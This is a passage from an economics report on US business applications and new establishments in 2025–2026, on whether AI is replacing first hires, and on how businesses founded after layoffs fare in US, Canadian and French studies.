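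Bank of America Institute's *Small Business Checkpoint* (2026) reported in March that high-propensity applications were up 15.1% in January from a year earlier, while applications with planned wages were down 4.4%. Both categories are meant to identify future employers, but they can move in opposite directions because planned-wage applications are only part of the high-propensity group. That group also includes applications from corporations and certain industries, whether or not the applicant gives a planned date for paying wages.

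The table splits the group using the Bureau's current figures, which put the high-propensity increase at 15.6%.

| High-propensity applications | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a first wage date | 40,672 | 38,891 | −4% |
| Without one | 87,911 | 109,695 | +25% |
| All | 128,583 | 148,586 | +16% |

January was a poor month to choose, because high-propensity applications in January 2025 were at their lowest since December 2020. Over the first ten months of 2026, high-propensity applications rose by only 6% from the year before. Planned-wage applications fell by 14%, a much worse result than the January figure suggests. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 34,131 of them in October, fewer than in any other month since the series began in 2004 except March and April 2020.

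Projected formations for the same ten months rose by 17%, faster than total applications, even though fewer applicants gave a date for paying wages, the answer most directly tied to hiring. Either other answers on the form must have outweighed the missing dates or the model must have changed, and the published counts don't show which. That is a reason to treat the 5.6% with some caution.

### AI in place of first hires, or more side businesses

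Bank of America Institute suggested that the January figures might reflect a "productivity push". The bank's small-business clients spent over 14% more on technology services, including AI, in February than a year earlier, and their payroll payments per client were nearly 5% below the 2024 average. Those clients include long-established firms, so these figures are weak evidence of what new founders do.

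The July follow-up, Bank of America Institute's *A new generation of business formation* (2026), has more direct evidence. In white-collar industries, applications from businesses planning to pay wages fell in June, while total applications grew strongly. The gap was widest in the information sector. The institute concluded that AI is likely playing a role.

Alternatively, more applicants may be starting side businesses that were never going to have staff. Williams (2026), of the Small Business Administration, found that retail accounted for 65.3% of the rise in applications in 2025 over the 2021 to 2024 average, and online selling is easy to do in the evenings. But in February 2026 retail applications dropped to 76,926, slightly below that average, while total applications were still almost 500,000. Retail can't explain why the total was still so high that month.

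Among the bank's customers, lower- and middle-income households accounted for most of the growth in payments to register companies. This fits people seeking extra income better than laid-off technology staff, though the institute thinks younger founders may be part of the reason.

Side businesses can't fully explain the drop in planned-wage applications, because the number of these applications has fallen, not just their share. AI or weak demand could be the cause. Among owners in Gusto's survey who had no plans to add staff, weak demand mattered more than AI.

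The fall seems too sudden for any of these causes. Planned-wage applications averaged about 43,500 a month from January to July 2025 and about 37,200 from September to December. Almost all of the drop came in August and September. Founders are unlikely to have learned to do without employees in two months. A change in the form, in how people fill it out or in the mix of filers would be more likely to cause such a sudden drop.

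Planned-wage applications fell by 23% between the third and fourth quarters of 2007, but the number of applicants who became employers fell by less than 2%. If the 2025 drop is similar, the Bank of America finding is much weaker evidence about hiring than it seems.

Payroll records could eventually help distinguish the two explanations. If AI is replacing first employees, applicants who give the same answers on their applications as earlier applicants did should hire less often, especially in software and consulting, but their sales should not fall. If side businesses are the reason, hiring rates within each type of applicant should stay about the same, and tax records should show many new owners still earning wages from an employer.

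### Applications and new workplaces

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, separately counts establishment births, which can be used to check whether filings lead to jobs. An establishment is usually a single place of work, such as a shop or an office. It counts as a birth when it reports employees for the first time or after at least a year without any.

In April 2026, O'Trakoun of the Richmond Fed compared these births with business applications. He found that the two had historically moved closely together and concluded that the rise in applications since early 2025 was likely to produce new businesses. He judged this from a chart, and his data on births ended in the second quarter of 2025, too early to show the effect of most of that rise.

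His colleague Yeh (2025) was more doubtful a year earlier. *Will the Pandemic Surge in Employer Business Formation Last?* found that new establishments followed applications up after 2020, reaching 378,000 a quarter at the end of 2021, 45% above the pre-pandemic level. They then fell steadily while applications stayed high. An annual Census count taken in March showed a rise of only 15%, which suggests that many of the new establishments closed quickly.

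The pandemic surge in business formation was real, even if it faded. Decker and Haltiwanger (2023), in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, found that the industries and places with the largest increases in applications also had large increases in new employers. They also found that applications and quits were closely linked, which suggests that many founders of that period left their jobs by choice.

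The newest figures show little sign of a second surge. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), published on 28 October, counts 323,000 births, which brought 949,000 jobs, in the first quarter of 2026. Right Now Oregon's *Nationwide private sector job losses exceed gains in second quarter 2025* (2026) gives unrevised figures of 309,000 births and 955,000 jobs for the second quarter of 2025. Births rose by about 5% over those three quarters, while the jobs they brought fell slightly. Both are about 15% below their peak at the end of 2021, although people now file more applications.

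It is too early to say that business births have again stopped following applications. In the pandemic, births peaked about a year after applications did. On that timing, the steep rise in applications in late 2025 would show up in births in late 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish those figures in mid-2027.

Births are also an imperfect check. They outnumber projected formations by almost four to one, partly because a new branch of an existing chain counts as a birth. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (Cao, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026) found that by 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.6 million more establishments than the Census Bureau, partly because the Census Bureau leaves out a growing number of employers that provide services to elderly and disabled people. Growth in births may therefore partly reflect demand for care.

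### Jobs for others and work for the founder

The increase in new employers could in principle create about as many jobs as companies have cut citing AI. The Bureau projects that applications from January to October 2026 will produce about 41,000 more new employers than applications from the same months of 2025. A new establishment starts with about three employees on average, so these additional employers would create roughly 120,000 jobs. Companies cited AI for 121,401 job cuts in the same ten months of 2026.

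That estimate is generous because the average of three includes new branches of large companies, and the jobs would arrive over the following year. If the Bureau later cut its 2026 projections by 13%, as it did for December 2025, nearly all of the extra employers would disappear from the estimate. Permanent closures eliminated 923,000 jobs in the second quarter of 2025, almost as many as new establishments added.

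Economists and investors disagree about how much the new firms will hire as they grow. *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok of Apollo, who expects the firms to create jobs as they scale and AI to strengthen the labor market. Andy Tang, a venture capital investor, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the startups he had spoken to were cutting their engineering teams by a third on average. The founders of TurboAI, which turns lecture notes into flashcards, bring in about $1 million a month with 13 employees and believe they would once have needed over 100. Slok's prediction is about hiring in later years, so current data can't test it, but a firm like TurboAI would have to grow a great deal before it employed that many people.

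Most new businesses will provide work only for their owners. The Census Bureau (2025) counted 29.8 million nonemployer businesses in 2022, with $1.7 trillion in receipts, or an average of about $57,000 each. Owners pay their business costs out of those receipts, so their average income is lower. In most industries, the count includes businesses with receipts of $1,000 or more, according to another Census Bureau release (2025), so it covers both people who sell a few crafts and full-time consultants.

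Businesses without employees were becoming more common well before the recent rise in filings. The Census Bureau tracks their growth from 2012 to 2023 in *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025), and notes that such a business may not be its owner's main source of income.

A laid-off analyst who starts a consultancy on her own replaces one job at most. Payroll figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics will still show that job as lost, because they leave out the self-employed. Her consultancy will help former colleagues who would rather be employed than start a business only if it grows enough to hire.

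## How businesses started after a layoff fare

No study seems to have followed businesses founded by people who lost their jobs to AI, so the evidence on how those businesses fare is indirect. These founders have had little time to succeed or fail, because about two-thirds of all the job cuts employers have ever attributed to AI came in 2026. Someone who lost a job after the May peak and started a business that summer has been running it for only a few months. Bena and colleagues checked whether founders took a pay cut when they started, but did not follow their later incomes.

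The closest substitutes are survival rates for new US employers and research on people whom earlier layoffs and recessions pushed into business.

### How long new employers last

Every March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts how many of each year's new establishments are still operating. Fairlie calculated the table's one-year survival rates for the Kauffman report. The five-year rate comes from Axios (2025) and the ten-year rate from the Bureau.

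| Time since opening | Opened in the year to | Still operating |
|---|---|---|
| One year | March 2018 | 79.4% |
| One year | March 2024 | 77.9% |
| Five years | March 2019 | 51.6% |
| Ten years | March 2013 | 34.7% |

New businesses are most likely to close in their first year. Of those that opened in the year to March 2019, 21% had closed by March 2020. In 2024, 51.6% were still open, so on average about 10% of the remaining businesses closed in each of the next four years.

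The one-year survival rate usually falls in recessions, and it reached 75.2% in 2009. The fall from 79.4% to 77.9% is small by comparison and means 15 more closures for every 1,000 new establishments. The latest figure covers businesses that opened before filings rose steeply in 2025, so it can't show whether that rise brought in weaker businesses.

Survival also varies by place and industry. Axios reports five-year survival rates of 57.6% in West Virginia, 43.2% in Missouri and 41.1% in Washington, the lowest of any state. Missouri had some of the fastest growth in state filings in September 2026, so fewer of its new employers may last than the national rate suggests. In the information sector, where a laid-off programmer might start a software firm, only 29.1% of new establishments lasted ten years.

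None of these rates covers one-person businesses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, a business's birth date is the first quarter in which it reports paid employment. If a bookkeeper works alone for three years and then hires an assistant, her business appears as a new one, while similar businesses that closed in those three years never appear. An owner who lets her only employee go and carries on alone no longer reports employment, so her business would look like a closure. If AI leads more owners to do this, the measured survival rate could fall even though their businesses are still running.

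The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually publishes its first-quarter data about six months after the quarter ends. The one-year survival rate for employers that open between April 2026 and March 2027 should therefore appear around autumn 2028. The data will not show which founders had been laid off.

New firms are also a better source of jobs than their closures suggest. Esposito and Zhang followed groups of new US firms during the spread of computers and found that each group still had about 80% of its original number of jobs after five years. Growth at the surviving firms must have replaced many of the jobs lost when others closed.

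### Survival, profit and the lost salary

A business can survive for years and still leave its owner worse off. Take the marketing analyst from the earlier example, who earned $80,000 before her layoff. Suppose her consultancy makes a profit of $48,000 in its second year. It has survived and it is profitable, but it replaces only part of her salary:

share of salary replaced = profit left for the owner ÷ salary before the layoff = $48,000 ÷ $80,000 = 60%

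Her old salary may be the wrong comparison, though, because she can't go back to it. If the best job she could find now pays $65,000, the business costs her $17,000 a year, not $32,000. The independence may be worth some of that to her.

Closing a business can also be a good result. Someone might freelance for eight months to earn an income while she looks for work, then close the business to take a well-paid job. She may be better off than a founder who keeps going for five years because nobody will hire her, even though the founder's business lasted longer.

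Much less is known about owners' incomes than about business survival. US businesses without employees average $57,000 in receipts, but that figure can't show how many laid-off founders have replaced their salaries.

### Canadian workers after mass layoffs

The most relevant study, *Aiming Low* (d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick, 2025), uses tax records that cover all Canadian workers and businesses from 2001 to 2021. It examines workers who had been with their employer for at least three years and were laid off between 2007 and 2015 in a mass layoff, meaning the employer dismissed at least 30% of its staff within a year. Canadian employers must report whether each departing worker quit or was laid off, so the researchers could exclude people who chose to leave. They matched each laid-off worker with a similar person in the same industry who had not been laid off.

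The laid-off workers' annual pay fell by about $15,000 at first and was still below its earlier level six years later. Some turned to self-employment. The share who owned an unincorporated business, such as a sole proprietorship, rose to about 2.5 percentage points above the share among matched workers. The gap in the share who opened a corporation in a given year peaked at about one point.

A mass layoff therefore added only a few business owners per hundred workers, in a population where about ten in a hundred own a business anyway. The estimate used earlier is higher, with 9% of unemployed Americans starting a business during a six-month job search, but it includes people who would have started one without losing a job.

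The researchers then compared the laid-off workers' firms with firms in the same industry and founding year whose founders had not been laid off. The table gives the average yearly difference over the five years after the founding year.

| Laid-off founders compared with others | Corporations | Unincorporated businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or revenue | $63,625 lower | $22,193 lower |
| Gross profit | $29,979 lower | $2,318 higher |

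The corporations also started with $136,552 less in assets. D'Astous and colleagues argue that a corporation requires money and business skills that people often lack after an unexpected layoff, while a simple business needs little of either. They suggest that people with no other income try harder to make a simple business profitable, while other founders may care more about being their own boss.

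The other founders' businesses had higher revenue than those of the laid-off founders. This makes it less likely that the whole explanation is instead that the other founders kept their jobs and ran their businesses in their spare time.

The profit advantage for unincorporated businesses is small and somewhat doubtful. In the founding year, the laid-off founders' revenue was $14,307 lower and their expenses were $9,063 lower. Those figures imply that profit was about $5,200 lower, but the study reports that it was $2,384 higher. The researchers capped extreme values of each variable separately, which may explain the mismatch. If so, the result could depend on how they treated a few unusually large or unprofitable businesses.

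The study also counts every firm that a laid-off worker founded within six years of the layoff, even if the worker found another job first and started the business years later by choice.

The advantage, if real, is over other founders. An extra $2,318 a year is only about 15% of the initial $15,000 fall in pay, and the comparison does not show whether the owners' total profit made up for their lost wages.

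A laid-off American who forms a one-person limited liability company doesn't fit clearly into one column. The company protects her personal assets, as a corporation would, but can be almost as simple to run as a sole proprietorship. The cheap one-person businesses in the October argument are probably closer to the second column.

### US graduates who entered a weak job market

Research on graduates is more encouraging. For *Forced Entrepreneurs*, Hacamo and Kleiner (2020) collected the LinkedIn career histories of about 640,000 skilled US workers, more than 35,000 of whom had founded a firm. They compared people of the same gender who had studied the same subject at the same college but graduated a year apart. Students can't easily predict the job market four years ahead, so a rise in state unemployment between the two years affects their job prospects somewhat at random.

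When unemployment was 10 percentage points higher, the share of graduates who started a business was roughly double the usual 2.2%, a difference of 2.1 points. Unemployment rarely rises that much, but if the effect is proportional, a one-point rise would add about two founders per thousand graduates.

Firms started by people who graduated into weak job markets were as large as those started by other graduates, and as likely to be bought or go public. They were more likely to survive, raise venture capital or obtain a patent.

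These founders are very different from a typical laid-off worker. Hacamo and Kleiner oversampled graduates of highly selective colleges, and 15% of the firms in their sample raised venture capital, nearly five times the usual rate for new firms. Most of the founders hadn't been laid off but had left college at a bad time, often with fewer financial commitments than someone in mid-career. Even in this group, only 24% of the firms were still in business in 2019, although this can't be compared with the five-year rate because the firms varied in age.

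The study also relies on what people put on their LinkedIn profiles. Someone who tried freelancing for three months and gave up may never mention it. If people pushed into business by a bad job market are more likely to leave out such failures, their firms will look more successful than they were.

Hacamo and Kleiner changed their explanation between the draft and the published paper, *Forced Entrepreneurs* (2022). In the draft, they surveyed more than 1,100 people from the sample and found that founders who had graduated into weak job markets were more averse to risk. They concluded that many capable people stay in safe jobs and start a business only when those jobs are scarce. In the published version, they instead emphasize that weak job markets disproportionately affect high earners, who start more successful firms.

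If the first explanation is right, many kinds of cautious employees might turn out to be good founders after an AI layoff. If the second is right, good results depend on AI layoffs affecting people who would have earned a lot anyway.

### When the unemployed had a safety net

Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, studied a French reform that made it safer for unemployed people to start a business by extending the protection of unemployment insurance to those who did. They compared industries where new firms usually start small, which the reform affected most, with industries where new firms start larger.

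The reform led to many more new firms. They started smaller than earlier firms but survived about as often, were about as productive and added staff at a similar pace. Their founders also had similar characteristics and expectations to earlier founders.

The insurance seems to have attracted some unemployed people with reasonable ideas who had been put off by the risk to their income, rather than people with poor ideas who now had less to lose. American founders mostly rely on savings for such protection, or on severance pay if they receive it. Kirk, the former Google manager, used his severance to start a software studio, so he had a private version of what the French reform offered.

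The result comes from firms started under a particular set of benefits, so it doesn't show that unemployed people without a safety net would do as well. Similar survival rates also don't measure how much the owners earned.

### Why the findings differ

The studies differ in how they define founders who were pushed into business. A consultant who is laid off with a year's severance pay and starts a firm without looking for a job would be a necessity entrepreneur in the Canadian study, because she was laid off. In Fairlie's US data, she would be an opportunity entrepreneur, because she was not looking for work. Hacamo and Kleiner use the unemployment rate when she left college, not the layoff.

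Fairlie, who discussed these definitions in a 2019 paper with the economist Frank Fossen, notes that necessity businesses "could eventually become very successful", so the label does not predict how a business will do.

Education and earning power probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. d'Astous and colleagues cite Babina (2020), who found good results among founders who left financially troubled employers, many of them highly paid workers with important skills. They also cite Galindo Da Fonseca (2022), who found that firms founded out of necessity do worse. Success seems to depend more on founders' education and skills than on whether they wanted to leave their jobs.

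In the Canadian data, a worker's rank on the old employer's pay scale made no significant difference to how the new firm performed. Having had coworkers who owned businesses did help, but mainly for people who started corporations. Managing staff inside a large company may teach people less about finding customers than working alongside a business owner does.

Low savings are another likely reason. After a mass layoff, Canadian workers became about five percentage points more likely to withdraw from their retirement accounts. People who are already using retirement savings to pay bills have little left to invest in a business, which fits the low starting assets of their corporations. They also have less time to find customers before they need to take a job.

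People who lose their jobs to AI may lack the advantages of the graduates in Hacamo and Kleiner's sample. Gupta and colleagues found that US start-ups whose work was more exposed to AI mainly cut junior staff and people who did routine projects. About half of those who left waited about six months for another job. The average salary at these start-ups was about $120,000, so even some junior staff may have had savings, but six months without pay would use up much of that money.

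This group also differs from the founders in news stories. King, who had many job offers when he opened his marketing agency, could have returned to a salaried job at any time. Someone who starts a business after six months of rejections has fewer options and probably less money, even if AI caused both layoffs.

### Whether AI improves a new firm's chances

A laid-off founder in 2026 has AI tools that the Canadian and French founders lacked. Gupta and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether such tools improve results. They followed 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They compared start-ups whose staff did more work that AI can do with those whose staff did less.

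After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed start-ups cut staff but contributed 64% more code to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. They also became 20% more likely to rank in the top quarter for sales and 21% more likely to raise venture capital.

The sales result is more convincing than the result for code, because more code does not necessarily mean more useful software, especially when a chatbot writes some of it. However, sales do not measure profit. The start-ups had 11 employees on average, and much of the benefit may have come from needing fewer of them, which would not help a founder who works alone.

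Start-ups whose founders had coding experience or a computer science degree made the biggest staff cuts, while having founded a company before made no clear difference. This suggests that a laid-off programmer could gain more from AI than a laid-off recruiter, although using fewer staff does not always mean earning more.

There is less evidence on survival. Marchesi and Tang found no change in the rate of business closures in industries where AI can help more, but their data end less than a year after ChatGPT's release, before many of the new firms had time to fail. Later work from the same project found that new firms in these industries were more likely to survive and grew faster. It also suggested that the most capable founders gain the most from cheaper experimentation.

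If AI makes it cheaper to test an idea, survival will also become a worse measure of success. The discussant whose slides ABFER published suggested that founders might "succeed quickly or fail fast". Suppose a founder using AI learns within two months, for $1,000, that nobody wants her app. Without AI, she might have spent a year and $20,000 finding out. Her business closes sooner, but she keeps most of her savings and can try something else.

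Dependence on a few suppliers is a newer risk. Bena and colleagues found that start-ups selling AI products overwhelmingly build on models from a few large companies. A supplier could raise its prices, withdraw a model or offer the same product itself. Broca, the solo founder who found Claude too expensive, switched to free models, but a founder whose product relies on one model's particular abilities might not be able to.

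### When many people enter the same market

Cheap tools can help each founder and still leave founders earning less on average. Suppose ten freelance designers share $600,000 of work a year, or $60,000 each, and five laid-off designers join them. If customers spend no more than before, average revenue falls to $40,000. If lower prices attract another $150,000 of work, the average is $50,000. All fifteen businesses might survive in both cases, so survival rates would not reflect the drop in revenue.

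The French reform offers some evidence of crowding. Hombert and colleagues found that jobs at the new firms replaced jobs at existing firms almost one for one, so an unemployed founder who hired two people may have added little to total employment.

This competition can still make the economy more productive. *Does Unemployment Insurance Stimulate Entrepreneurship?*, a summary in the business school HEC Paris's *HEC Stories*, reports that the new companies were generally more productive than existing companies of the same size. Customers may benefit, but some workers at the older firms lose their jobs.

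AI made it easier for people to launch a digital product alone, but not to get it noticed. Kim and colleagues found that teams took a growing share of the highest-ranked places on Product Hunt, even though launches by individuals grew nearly 90% more than launches by teams. An individual's chance of a top place, relative to a team's, must therefore have fallen by nearly half or more.

An app can earn one person a living without ranking high. But a laid-off founder who needs to replace a salary has to find paying customers, and that is harder when thousands of similar products appear at once.

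Not all the evidence points to falling returns. Bena and colleagues found that employment at very young US firms rose by about 7% in industries more exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, and that their employees' average monthly pay rose by about 5%. If new firms were already undercutting one another severely, pay and hiring would probably be weaker.

New firms in the exposed industries also became more spread out across the country, particularly into places with few specialized workers or venture capital investors. Someone who sells to local customers, such as a small-town bookkeeper, could therefore face little competition, but the spread makes no difference to someone who sells software online, because rivals compete for the same customers wherever they are.

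The pay figures come from payroll records, though, so they cover employees of new firms but not founders who work alone. A freelance copywriter who has halved her rates to keep her clients would not appear in them.
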